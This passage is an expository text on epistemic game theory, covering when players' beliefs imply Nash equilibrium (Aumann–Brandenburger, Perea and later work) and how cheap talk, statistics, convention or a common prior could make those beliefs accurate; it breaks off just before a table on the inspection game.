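Before 1995, many theorists thought that equilibrium depends on common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen works that assert or suggest such a link. For example, David Kreps and Robert Wilson wrote in 1982 that Nash's concept supposes that the players' strategies are common knowledge. The idea is natural enough, since Ann plays her part because Bob plays his, he plays his because she plays hers, and so on. Aumann wrote in 1987 that the assumption of common knowledge "underlies all of game theory". He and Brandenburger withdrew this claim in 1995, saying that it had seemed sound at the time.

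Theorem A requires only the lowest orders of belief. Each player has a conjecture about the other's choice, and a belief about the other's payoffs, conjecture and rationality. The theorem does not depend on what Bob thinks Ann believes about his rationality. Its premises imply that each player believes the conjectures form an equilibrium, but not that each believes that the other believes this.

An example from Perea, which also works in Rowena and Colin's game with new types, shows how much the players' higher-order beliefs can differ. Rowena plays C and is certain of c, while Colin plays c and is certain of C. Each believes that the other is rational and has a correct belief about the other's conjecture, so the premises hold. But Rowena thinks that Colin regards her as irrational. She thinks he believes that she will play C while expecting d, even though C would then give her 0 and D would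 give her 1. There is therefore mutual but not common belief in rationality, and the conjectures still form an equilibrium.

In the experiments on depth of reasoning, few of Kneeland's subjects held high orders of belief in rationality, but most believed that others are rational, which is all that Theorem A requires about rationality. The premise about conjectures is harder to satisfy. Most people can probably form a belief about what someone else expects, but the theorem requires them to be certain of that belief and the belief to be correct.

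For this reason, Dekel and Siniscalchi are not satisfied with the theorem as a justification of equilibrium. They see it as a more exact version of the textbook idea that equilibrium is rationality plus correct beliefs, and they conclude that equilibrium "cannot arise out of strategic reasoning alone". This seems a fair judgement, because the theorem identifies which beliefs have to be correct but doesn't explain why they would be.

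### Versions that use common belief

Earlier versions of the theorem made stronger assumptions. Tan and Werlang proved in 1988 that if the payoffs, the conjectures and the players' rationality are all common belief, the conjectures form an equilibrium. Theorem A requires only mutual belief in each of the three for the same conclusion.

In 1989, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel found that when the payoffs and conjectures in a two-player game are common belief, the conjectures form an equilibrium if and only if rationality is also common belief. Aumann and Brandenburger give driving on the right as an example. When everyone knows the convention, and knows that everyone knows it, the convention is an equilibrium exactly when it is common belief that everyone is acting rationally.

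This result shows that common belief in the conjectures separates equilibrium from rationalizability. In Myerson's game, adding this condition reduces the six rationalizable strategies to b and e. The chain of beliefs that supported strategy a fails because in it Ann thinks that Bob is wrong about her. If Bob knew that she expected d, he would expect her to choose a and best respond with f. Ann would know this, so she could no longer expect d.

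Aumann and Brandenburger note that a similar equivalence holds with mutual belief. If each player is sure of the payoffs and right about the other's conjecture, then each believes the other to be rational exactly when the conjectures form an equilibrium. Theorem A gives one direction. For the other, suppose the conjectures form an equilibrium. Bob then gives positive probability only to strategies that are best responses to Ann's conjecture, and he knows her conjecture, so he must believe that she is rational. Aumann and Brandenburger consider this direction less interesting than Brandenburger and Dekel's version because it establishes only mutual belief in rationality.

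Polak (1999), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality*, showed that common belief in rationality can be derived rather than assumed. Suppose the payoffs and conjectures are common belief, but rationality is only assumed to be mutual belief. By Theorem A, the conjectures form an equilibrium. In every case that either player thinks possible, or thinks the other thinks possible, and so on to any order, the players hold these same conjectures, and each is certain that the other will choose a strategy that has positive probability under the conjectures. All such strategies are best responses because the conjectures form an equilibrium. Each player therefore believes that the other is rational, believes that the other believes the same about them, and so on.

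Common belief in the payoffs, which economists call complete information, does not by itself imply common belief in rationality. In Perea's example the payoffs are common belief, but rationality is not, because Rowena thinks that Colin is wrong about what she expects. The conjectures must be common belief too. *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality* (Polak 1997), an earlier version of the paper, also covers games in which the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In those games, whether common belief in rationality follows depends on how the game is formally defined.

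### Every equilibrium satisfies the premises in some situation

The premises are not necessary, but a kind of converse holds. For any equilibrium of any game, we can construct a belief system in which the players' conjectures are that equilibrium and all the premises are true.

In the inspection game, we give Ann one type that inspects and one that doesn't. Both of them believe that Bob violates with probability 1/5. We give Bob one type that violates and one that complies, both of which believe that Ann inspects with probability 1/4. Every type is rational, because each player is indifferent between the two strategies. Every type of Ann has the same conjecture, and so does every type of Bob, so the conjectures are common belief. The players even have a common prior, meaning that all their beliefs follow from one probability distribution once each has learned their own type:

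| | Bob violates | Bob complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann inspects** | 1/20 | 4/20 |
| **Ann does not inspect** | 3/20 | 12/20 |

The same construction works in general, with one type for each pure strategy that has positive probability in the equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger conclude that their premises don't exclude any equilibrium and in that sense are not too strong.

The converse also means that the premises give no basis for choosing between equilibria. Rowena and Colin's game has three: (C, c), (D, d), and a mixed equilibrium in which C and c each have probability 1/3. The players can hold accurate and mutually believed conjectures that match any of these, including the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of only 2/3.

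### Three or more players

With two players, a conjecture about the other player's choice has the same form as a mixed strategy. With three, each player's conjecture is a probability distribution over pairs of choices by the other two. Two players may disagree about the third, so it may be unclear whose conjecture should represent the third player's mixed strategy. Even if the players agree on the probabilities of each player's choices, someone may believe that the other two players' choices are correlated, whereas a Nash equilibrium treats them as independent.

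Aumann and Brandenburger's example adds a third player, Matt, who chooses west or east. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins 1 if their choices match, and Colin wins 1 if they don't. Matt's choice doesn't affect their payoffs. If he chooses west, he gets 3 when their choices match and 0 when they don't. If he chooses east, he gets 2 either way.

Rowena thinks that Colin is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and he thinks the same of her. Both are certain that Matt will go west. Matt also thinks that each of them is equally likely to choose heads or tails, but he believes that their choices are correlated:

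| Matt's conjecture | Colin: heads | Colin: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: heads** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Rowena: tails** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

He therefore assigns probability 3/4 to a match and expects 2.25 from going west, which is better than 2. All three players are rational, and the payoffs, their rationality and the full conjectures are common belief. Any two players also agree about the third. The conjectures still don't form an equilibrium, because if Rowena and Colin mixed independently with probability 1/2 each, their choices would match half the time and going west would give Matt only 1.5.

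The players in this example have no common prior. Rowena thinks a match has probability 1/2 whichever side she chooses, so under a common prior the overall probability of a match would have to be 1/2. But Matt's belief would require it to be 3/4.

Theorem B, Aumann and Brandenburger's result for three or more players, therefore assumes a common prior. It also requires common belief in the full conjectures, but only mutual belief in the payoffs and in rationality. Under these conditions, all the other players hold the same conjecture about each player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

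The proof shows how these two assumptions rule out correlation. When the conjectures are common belief, Rowena's conjecture about the others is the same whichever action she chooses. Under a common prior, her action therefore carries no information about theirs. The same is true of Colin and Matt, so the three choices are independent. Everyone's belief about Rowena must also match the prior, so Colin and Matt cannot disagree about her.

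Weaker assumptions about the conjectures are not enough. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a common prior under which Matt holds the same correlated conjecture as before, and the conjectures are a matter of mutual but not common belief. By enlarging the example, they can extend the mutual belief to any finite order without producing an equilibrium. They also show that common belief in what each player expects of each of the others individually does not suffice.

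If the players are instead assumed to agree about each other and to regard the others' choices as independent, mutual belief in the conjectures is enough for any number of players. Aumann and Brandenburger mention this version but find independence dubious as an assumption, though not necessarily as a conclusion.

The theorem also depends on how a common prior is defined. Dekel and Siniscalchi leave a player's own action out of the player's type, and on their definition Matt's correlated belief is compatible with a common prior. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.4 to each of the two matches and 0.1 to each of the two mismatches, and each player has only one type. Rowena and Colin each expect heads and tails with equal probability, but Matt expects a match with probability 0.8 and goes west. Dekel and Siniscalchi recover the theorem by adding the condition that a player's action reveals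 nothing about the other players beyond what the player's type reveals.

Later work weakened the assumptions of Theorem B. Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, required less common knowledge and replaced the common prior with "action-consistency". Players with a common prior can never all expect to gain from a bet against each other, even a bet about what someone privately believes. Action-consistency rules out only the mutually attractive bets that players could settle by observing what everyone does. Matt and Rowena violate even this weaker condition in Aumann and Brandenburger's example. Suppose Rowena pays Matt 1 if her choice matches Colin's, and Matt pays her 2 if it doesn't. Matt expects to gain 0.25 and Rowena expects to gain 0.5.

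Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium*, went further by imposing conditions on only some pairs of players. Their working paper, *Pairwise interactive knowledge and Nash equilibrium*, states the conditions as pairwise common knowledge of conjectures and pairwise mutual knowledge of rationality. These conditions do not require mutual belief in rationality throughout the group, so in a large group they can hold even if some players doubt that others are rational.

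### Doing without belief in the other player's rationality

A recent result for two players does not require either player to believe that the other is rational. In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) object that Aumann and Brandenburger assume far more than that each player is rational. Brandl and Brandt start from a judgement about which strategies are "plausible" for each player, both in the game itself and in every smaller game obtained by removing strategies. These judgements must satisfy two conditions.

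- *Rationality:* some single belief about the opponent makes all of a player's plausible strategies best responses.
- *Inheritance:* if we discard some implausible strategies, every plausible strategy remains plausible in the smaller game.

In the inspection game, suppose that only inspecting is plausible for Ann and only violating is plausible for Bob. If we discard Ann's option of not inspecting, inheritance requires violating to remain plausible. But violating is now strictly dominated, because it gives Bob −3 and complying gives him 0. The same argument, applied to whichever player would want to switch, excludes every other combination except the one in which all four strategies are plausible. These are the strategies with positive probability in the equilibrium.

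The two conditions rule out more in Myerson's game. Rationalizability lets each strategy have its own supporting belief, but Brandl and Brandt's rationality condition requires a single belief to support all of a player's plausible strategies, so a and c cannot both be plausible for Ann. Any judgement that also satisfies inheritance leaves only b and e. If we keep inheritance but let each strategy have its own supporting belief again, the largest solution is exactly the set of rationalizable strategies.

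Brandl and Brandt's main theorem is about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For almost all such games, the two conditions select exactly the strategies that have positive probability in equilibrium, both in the game and in every smaller game. In other two-player games, several solutions may satisfy the conditions, as in Rowena and Colin's coordination game, or none may, even if the full game has only one equilibrium.

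The players must still share an understanding that plausible strategies stay plausible when other strategies are removed, so this approach replaces one interactive assumption with another. Its conclusion is also weaker than Theorem A's. In the inspection game, Theorem A fixes the conjectures at 1/4 and 1/5, while Brandl and Brandt's conditions establish only that all four strategies are plausible, without determining their probabilities.

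## Nash equilibrium in the beliefs of a single player

Theorem A requires each player to be right about the other's conjecture, which neither can check in a one-shot game. Ann has only her own beliefs about what Bob will do and what he thinks. Perea therefore places conditions on only one player's beliefs. He argues that earlier results tacitly rely on communication, because players who have neither reported their beliefs nor seen each other play have no reason to be right about each other. Hu and Kaneko also treat Nash's theory as an account of how one player predicts and decides before the game.

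In the inspection game's equilibrium, a violation has probability 1/5 and an inspection has probability 1/4. In Theorem A, the first probability is Ann's conjecture about Bob, and the second is Bob's conjecture about Ann. Perea attributes both to Ann. She assigns probability 1/5 to a violation and thinks that Bob assigns probability 1/4 to an inspection. Bob's actual beliefs don't matter, so the pair is still an equilibrium even if he is certain that she will inspect.

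### Nash strategies that no equilibrium plays

If Ann's beliefs form an equilibrium in this sense, she can rationally choose any Nash strategy that is a best response to her conjecture. Some Nash strategies have probability 0 in every equilibrium. In Perea's example, each player has two strategies, and one equilibrium pairs the row player's strategy b with an even mixture of the column player's strategies. The row player's other strategy, a, is an equally good response to that mixture, but it has probability 0 in every equilibrium.

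The inspection game has the same feature if we reduce Bob's payoff from an undetected violation from 1 to 0. Bob then strictly prefers to comply if he assigns any positive probability to an inspection, and Ann strictly prefers not to inspect if Bob is sure to comply. So Ann never inspects in equilibrium. But if Bob is certain that Ann won't inspect, he is indifferent between complying and violating, so there is an equilibrium in which she never inspects and he violates with probability 1/5. Ann is also indifferent at that probability, which makes inspecting a Nash strategy.

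On the one-person reading, Ann can assign probability 1/5 to a violation, believe that Bob is certain she won't inspect, and still inspect. She thinks he is right about her beliefs and wrong only about which of two equally good options she will choose.

### The conditions and the theorem

Perea's model uses types that specify a player's beliefs but not their action. For two players, he defines two conditions:

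- *Belief in the opponent's rationality:* Ann gives positive probability to a choice by a type of Bob's only if the choice is a best response to that type's conjecture.
- *Self-referential beliefs:* if Ann gives something a certain probability, she believes that Bob believes she gives it that probability.

The second condition amounts to Ann believing that Bob is right about her whole belief hierarchy, including what she thinks he believes about her.

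The theorem states that if Ann meets both conditions, and believes that Bob meets both, then every strategy that is rational for her is a Nash strategy. For two players, the proof runs as follows:

1. Call Ann's type t. Different types have different beliefs in this model, so if she thinks Bob is right about all her beliefs, she is certain that he is certain her type is t.
2. Let s be any type of Bob's that she considers possible. She believes that his beliefs are self-referential too, so s is certain that Ann is certain his type is s.
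3. But s is also certain that Ann's type is t. Type t must therefore be certain that Bob's type is s, which means that Ann has only one type of Bob in mind.
4. Let q be t's conjecture about Bob, and p be s's conjecture about Ann. Since Ann believes that Bob is rational, every strategy with positive probability in q is a best response to p.
5. Since she believes that Bob believes she is rational, every strategy with positive probability in p is a best response to q.
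6. So p and q form an equilibrium. Ann's own choice is a best response to q, which makes it a Nash strategy.

In the inspection game, these conditions fix Ann's conjecture at 1/5 through the same cycle of reasoning as in the last section, except that every step is now something Ann thinks, whereas the earlier cycle used two people's actual beliefs.

Conversely, a player can choose any Nash strategy while meeting all the conditions. Given an equilibrium in which the strategy is a best response, it is enough to give each player a single type whose conjecture comes from that equilibrium and who is certain of the other player's type. This works even if the equilibrium is mixed, because these types don't fix the players' actions.

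### Ways for the theorem to fail

Perea shows by examples that none of the conditions can be dropped. Two of his examples can be adapted to Myerson's game, where b is Ann's only Nash strategy. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will choose d and that he is certain she will choose a. She also thinks that each of them is certain of the other's beliefs. Strategy a is her best response to d, so Bob, as she imagines him, is right to think her rational. But d is a bad reply to a, because it gives him 0 and f would give him 3. Ann meets every condition except belief in Bob's rationality, and she chooses a, which is not a Nash strategy.

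Suppose instead that Ann thinks Bob is certain she will choose c. His choice of d is then rational. But he also knows that she expects d, and c would give her 0 against d, so he must think she is irrational. Ann meets every condition except the belief that Bob believes in her rationality, and she again chooses a.

It is less obvious why Ann must believe that Bob's beliefs are self-referential. In the inspection game, suppose she gives probability 0.8 to a Bob who thinks an inspection is 50 per cent likely and complies, and 0.2 to a Bob who is certain there will be no inspection and violates. Both types of Bob choose rationally, and both know what she believes. Since she thinks Bob violates with probability 1/5, she is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so each type can also regard her as rational. But neither type thinks she is right about him, because both know she is unsure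 which one he is. On average, she thinks Bob gives an inspection probability 0.4 rather than the equilibrium value of 1/4, so her beliefs are not an equilibrium. Her choice is still a Nash strategy, because every strategy in this game is, but Perea gives another game in which dropping this condition leads to a choice that is not a Nash strategy.

### Why strategy a needs a mistaken opponent

In the chain of beliefs that supported strategy a in Myerson's game, Ann thought that Bob was wrong about her. Perea proves that if Ann believes that Bob is rational and that he believes she is rational, any chain that supports strategy a must include such a mistake.

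Action a is a best response for Ann only if she gives d a probability of at least 1/2, and d is a best response for Bob only if he gives c a probability of at least 1/2. Since Ann thinks Bob is rational, she must think it at least 50 per cent likely that he gives c that much probability. She also thinks that he believes she is rational, so if he expects c, he must attribute to her a conjecture that makes c a best response. No conjecture makes both a and c best responses, so this can't be the conjecture she has. Ann therefore thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that Bob gives a probability of at least 50 per cent to something false about her.

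This doesn't make *a* an irrational choice. People often misjudge each other, and Ann may have good reason to think that Bob has misjudged her.

*Tutorial on Epistemic Game Theory* (Perea 2018) gives a more familiar example. A teacher announces a surprise exam for the following week. The student chooses a day to start studying, from Saturday to Wednesday, and the teacher chooses an exam day, from Monday to Friday. The student needs two days of study to pass, and six will also earn her father's praise, but each day of study lowers her payoff. The teacher likes her to study, and gains even more if she fails.

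Every starting day is possible under common belief in rationality, but only Saturday and Wednesday are Nash strategies. Both are best responses to an exam on Friday, which the teacher would choose if he expected the student to start on Saturday. A student who starts on Sunday might expect the exam on Tuesday because she believes the teacher expects her to start on Monday. In her view, he expects this because he mistakenly thinks she expects the exam on Wednesday.

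The student who expects a Friday exam has what Perea calls a simple belief hierarchy, because two beliefs generate all of it. She expects Friday, thinks the teacher expects her to start on Saturday, thinks he thinks she expects Friday, and so on. Perea proves that a player with a simple hierarchy has common belief in rationality if and only if the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. His conditions from 2007 produce a simple hierarchy in two-player games, so common belief in rationality follows from them. Common belief in rationality isn't essential to equilibrium, however. Bach and Perea (2020), in *Generalized Nash equilibrium without common belief in rationality*, characterise Nash equilibrium in a way that neither uses nor implies it.

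### Different equilibria in mind

Two players who both meet the conditions of Perea's theorem may still not be in equilibrium with each other. Perea shows this with a coordination game, but Rowena and Colin's game from the last section, in which they get nothing unless they match, works equally well.

Suppose Rowena is certain that Colin will choose c, that he is certain she will choose C, and that each of them knows what the other believes. Colin has the corresponding beliefs about d and D. Both players meet all of Perea's conditions, and each has an equilibrium in mind. But Rowena chooses C, Colin chooses d, and they get nothing. Rowena was wrong to be certain that Colin knew her beliefs, and Colin made the same mistake about her.

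The same failure could occur if both ways of matching gave each player a payoff of 1, as in a coordination game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The payoffs would then give the players no reason to expect one rather than the other. So even if Colin should have expected (C, c) here because both players prefer it, that reasoning wouldn't prevent the failure in every game.

The problem disappears in a two-player game with only one equilibrium. If Ann and Bob both meet Perea's conditions in the inspection game, both must have the probabilities 1/5 and 1/4 in mind. Ann thinks that Bob assigns probability 1/4 to an inspection, Bob thinks that Ann assigns probability 1/5 to a violation, and both are right. Each also believes that the other is right about them, and this is true because only one pair of beliefs meets the conditions in this game. If a game has several equilibria, something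 else has to bring the players to the same one.

### Believed accuracy and actual accuracy

Conversely, one player can be right about what the other expects even if the other believes the first is wrong. In Perea's example from the last section, Rowena and Colin are right about each other's conjectures, so Theorem A applies. But Rowena thinks that Colin is wrong about what she expects and that he considers her irrational, so she doesn't meet Perea's conditions.

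Neither set of conditions implies the other. Aumann and Brandenburger restrict both players' beliefs, but they assume less about each player. Ann doesn't need to think that Bob believes she is rational, because half of their proof uses Bob's actual beliefs. Perea derives that half from what Ann thinks Bob believes, so he has to assume more about Ann but doesn't need to assume anything about Bob.

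In 2006, Geir Asheim proposed a condition that combines both kinds of accuracy. If each player believes that the other is rational and is certain of the other's actual type, their conjectures form an equilibrium. Perea points out that each player then also meets Perea's own conditions, because Ann is certain that Bob has his actual type, and that type is certain of hers. Rowena and Colin could not fail to match under Asheim's condition, since neither could be wrong about which equilibrium the other has in mind. But the condition requires each player to be right about the other's entire belief hierarchy, whereas Theorem A requires them to be right only about the other's conjecture. Tan and Werlang had used a similar condition in 1988, but they also assumed common belief in rationality.

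### Projecting one's own beliefs

Perea defended self-referential beliefs in 2007 as a way of coping with ignorance. If Ann has little information about Bob, and no serious hint that he reasons differently from her, she can use her own beliefs as a "focal point" for his. She is right about her own beliefs, so she supposes that he is right about them too. If she expects people to be rational, she can suppose that he expects this too.

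He uses the same argument for projective beliefs, one of the two conditions he adds for games with three or more players. A player with projective beliefs thinks that the other players share her beliefs about any third player. Rowena, for example, thinks that Colin's beliefs about Matt are the same as hers. The other condition, conditional independence, requires Matt to treat Rowena's and Colin's choices as independent given their beliefs. The correlated conjecture that prevented an equilibrium in the three-player example violates this condition, because Matt is certain of their beliefs and still expects their choices to match three times out of four.

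The argument works better for projective than for self-referential beliefs. Rowena and Colin both observe Matt from outside, so if Rowena knows of no difference in their information, it is natural for her to expect Colin to reach a similar view of Matt. But Ann has direct access to her own beliefs, and she knows that Bob does not. Her ignorance about Bob gives her no reason to think he knows what she believes. The condition requires her to be certain of one view that Bob has of her, but it seems more reasonable for her to consider many that he might have.

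*Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025), however, argues that the assumption of correct beliefs may not be appropriate when players have few or no precedents, because they lack a clear benchmark for their expectations. Perea has also changed his mind. In *Simple belief hierarchies* (2012), he describes the conditions that separate equilibrium from common belief in rationality as "rather artificial", and recommends common belief in rationality as the more natural concept. In his 2018 tutorial, he calls the assumption that opponents are right about one's beliefs "very questionable".

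Projection is most plausible when both players have only the description of the game to reason from, and that description leads to a single answer. Ann might then think that Bob can work out her beliefs by doing the same calculation. In the coordination game, she would also have to suppose that he shares her hunch.

The defence fails when Ann knows something relevant that she thinks Bob doesn't know she knows. Suppose an anonymous tip that he is planning a violation leads her to raise her probability of one from 1/5 to 0.9. She thinks that Bob, unaware of the tip, still believes her conjecture is 1/5 and assigns probability 1/4 to an inspection. At 1/4 he is indifferent, so a violation would be rational for him, and he can still consider her rational because he thinks she is indifferent too. Ann can therefore still believe that he is rational and that he believes she is. But she can no longer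 think he is right about her conjecture, and the conjectures 0.9 and 1/4 are not an equilibrium.

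## Where accurate beliefs about the other player could come from

Theorem A requires Ann and Bob to be right about each other's conjectures, and rationality alone does not ensure that they are. Projecting one's own beliefs onto the other player is unreliable, as the last section showed. Players might also arrive at accurate beliefs by talking to each other, consulting statistics, following a convention or starting from the same prior probabilities.

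### Talking before play

Economists call talk "cheap" when it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Many have assumed that two players who can talk will agree on an equilibrium and keep to it, since neither can gain by breaking the agreement alone.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject this as a general rule and propose two tests for a player's announcement of a plan. The announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise.

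In Rowena and Colin's coordination game, Rowena's statement "I will choose C" passes both tests. If Colin believes it, he will choose c, and Rowena will then want to choose C. If she planned to choose D, she would want him to choose d, so she would have no reason to say C. This statement is enough to prevent the failure in the last section, where each player had a different equilibrium in mind.

Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) gives an example in which talk should not work this way. In a common version, two hunters can catch a stag only if both pursue it, but either can catch rabbits alone.

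| | Colin hunts stag | Colin hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Rowena hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Hunting stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria, and both players prefer the first. Colin should hunt stag only if he thinks Rowena is at least 7/8 likely to hunt stag too. Suppose she promises that she will. The promise is self-committing, because if Colin believes it and hunts stag, she gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling, because even if she secretly intends to hunt rabbits, she wants Colin to hunt stag, which gives her 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise whatever she intended, so Aumann concluded that it gives Colin no information about what she will do.

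The argument changed John Harsanyi's mind. In 1988, he and Reinhard Selten had proposed that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone over one that is safer. In 1995, he replaced this rule with one that selects the safer equilibrium, which in this game is hunting rabbits.

Joseph Farrell replied in 1988, when Aumann's argument was already circulating, that its force depends on when the speaker chooses her move. The argument is compelling if Rowena chooses her move before her message. But if she speaks first and then thinks Colin believed her, hunting stag is her best response. Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a lot.

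Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both claims with 252 people in Barcelona, using three games with the structure of the stag hunt. When one player could send the other a written message before either chose, 95 per cent of the messages promised the stag strategy. Both players chose it after 282 of these 315 promises. Without messages, players chose it 29 to 40 per cent of the time, depending on the game. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction, as Farrell had suggested.

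Honesty alone does not explain the senders' behaviour. Charness also had some subjects play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In that game, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much less support for talk as a source of accurate beliefs. They had 160 subjects in Manchester play one of two games, and in some sessions both players announced their intentions first. One game had the structure of the stag hunt. In the other, the safe strategy paid the same amount whatever the other player did, so a player who intended to use it had no reason to mislead the other. When both players announced the risky strategy, they followed through more than 96 per cent of the time in the second game, but less than half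 the time in the stag hunt.

Talk even made equilibrium less common in their stag hunt. The share of pairs that reached the better equilibrium rose from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, but the share that reached no equilibrium rose from 27 to 47 per cent.

Risk probably doesn't explain the difference between the two experiments, because the riskiest of Charness's games has the same 7/8 threshold as the stag hunt in Manchester. But in Barcelona only one player sent a message, and it was on paper rather than on a computer. Both experiments show that talk changes behaviour even when the speaker has a motive to mislead. Whether trusting a promise gives the listener an accurate belief depends on how often people in that setting keep their promises, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

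Talk is even less useful in the inspection game, because Ann wants Bob to believe the opposite of what she intends. If she intends to inspect, she wants him to think she will stay away and so violate, because she gets 1 for catching him and −1 for a wasted inspection. If she intends to stay away, she wants him to expect an inspection. Bob's promise to comply is no more informative, because he would also want to make it if he intended to violate.

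Talk also depends on a shared understanding that players don't get from being rational. If Colin ignores everything Rowena says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. This "babbling" is an equilibrium in every game with cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the players have no motive to deceive, because real people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Their description of people is sensible, but it relies on a common language, which is a convention.

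### Statistics about a population

Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a player can sometimes know another's conjecture without any conversation. For example, a car salesman may have statistics on how customers bargain. If a buyer knows those statistics, she knows how he expects her to bargain. He may not realise that she knows, but Theorem A doesn't require him to.

They say the story has pros and cons and that they don't want to make too much of it. One difficulty is that the salesman can also see the customer and may adjust his estimate because of her clothes or car, and she can't be certain how. The example is more convincing for an insurance company that knows only a few recorded facts about each customer. Even then, the customer's knowledge covers only half of what Theorem A requires, because the company must also know what she expects it to do.

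Published figures could give the players both their conjectures and knowledge of each other's conjectures. Suppose the inspectorate publishes the share of firms that violate the rule and the share it inspects. Ann uses the violation rate as her conjecture about Bob, Bob uses the inspection rate as his conjecture about Ann, and each knows that the other does this. If they also believe each other to be rational, Theorem A implies that the violation rate must be 1/5 and the inspection rate 1/4. If the published violation rate were 0.3, Bob would be certain that Ann will inspect, and he would stop using the published inspection rate to predict her choice.

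Statistics can therefore give players accurate beliefs about each other, but rational players will keep relying on them only if the population is already in equilibrium. Statistics don't show how the population reached equilibrium. It may have done so because people learn from past play.

### Convention and salience

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how people can coordinate without making an agreement. Roughly, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it if others do. A driver in France expects oncoming drivers to keep to the right, and expects them to expect the same of her. Both expectations are correct because the drivers all grew up with the same practice.

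Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that people can often coordinate even without an established practice. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't arranged a place, and the most popular answer was Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that focal points depend on information that isn't in the payoff table, such as the names of the strategies or the players' common experiences. For example, if Rowena and Colin have always chosen C and c together, each has good reason to expect the same again.

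Someone who has seen how people behave has ordinary evidence that others will choose the salient option. A critic can object that salience gives a rational player no reason to act. You have a reason to go to Grand Central only if the other person will go there, and they have a reason to go only if they expect the same of you, so the reasoning is still circular. This is a good objection to deriving coordination from rationality, but it does not show that the players' expectations are unjustified, because those expectations are accurate thanks to the players' knowledge of people, not the theory of rational choice.

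This also means that convention is only as reliable as the players' shared background. Two people from different cities may find different places salient. Farrell and Rabin add that a focal point is seldom the best solution, because it isn't tailored to the situation. In their example, two colleagues want to eat together in a town with three restaurants that would each give them a payoff of 3 and a diner by the railway station that would give them 1. If the station is the natural meeting place, they will meet at the diner, whereas a short conversation would get them to one of the better restaurants. Farrell and Rabin concede that a rigid convention may do better than talk when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best and it is unclear who should decide.

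Lewis's account of convention applies to coordination problems, where each player wants to conform if the others do. The inspection game has no such convention, because it has no equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice.

### A common prior

A more ambitious proposal is that players will be right about each other on average if they have a common prior over everything, including their own choices. Aumann (1987) argued in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that people with different information may reasonably disagree about probabilities, but that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis to disagree. He contrasted probabilities with tastes. We ask experts how likely things are, and we criticise people who let their wishes affect their estimates, but it makes no sense to ask an expert what one ought to like.

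He also argued that we can conclude very little from theory without this assumption. In his example, the column player pays the row player the amount in the table.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee winning at least 1 by choosing top, and the column player can guarantee losing no more than 1 by choosing left. But suppose they never make these obvious choices, and disagree about how their other choices are correlated. The row player thinks the outcome will be one of the two cells worth 9 with probability 2/3, and the column player thinks this probability is only 1/3. Each then expects to win 3 from the other. Both are rational, and this is common belief, but at least one of them is wrong about the probability.

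With a common prior, common belief in rationality leads to a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of choices such that, if someone drew a combination and told each player only their own part, each player would be willing to follow the instruction as long as the others did.

Aumann's proof is only a few lines long. A rational player's strategy is a best response given the information they have when they choose it. It is therefore also a best response on average over all the situations in which they choose it, which are the situations in which they would be instructed to play it. Because the players share a prior, the same distribution meets this condition for all of them.

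A correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the game of chicken, each player can yield or dare.

| | Colin yields | Colin dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Rowena dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the common prior gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except the one where both dare. When Rowena's information leads her to yield, she thinks Colin is equally likely to yield or dare. She expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring, so yielding is rational. When she dares, she is certain that he will yield, so she gets 7 instead of the 6 she would get by yielding. The same holds for Colin. Each player gets 5 on average, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

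If both yield, each assigns probability 1/2 to the other yielding. The mixed equilibrium requires 2/3, so their conjectures are not a Nash equilibrium. Theorem A doesn't apply because neither player is certain of the other's conjecture. Colin, for example, thinks Rowena may have dared, in which case she would be certain that he yields. A common prior and common belief in rationality are therefore not enough to give the players accurate beliefs about each other's conjectures.

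In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, Halpern and Moses (2018) present the missing condition as independence. A correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium if the players' choices are independent under the common prior. Rowena's choice then gives no information about Colin's, so her conjecture about his choice is the same whatever she does, and he can be certain what that conjecture is.

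In the inspection game, we don't have to assume independence, because it follows from the payoffs. Let the common prior give these probabilities to the four outcomes:

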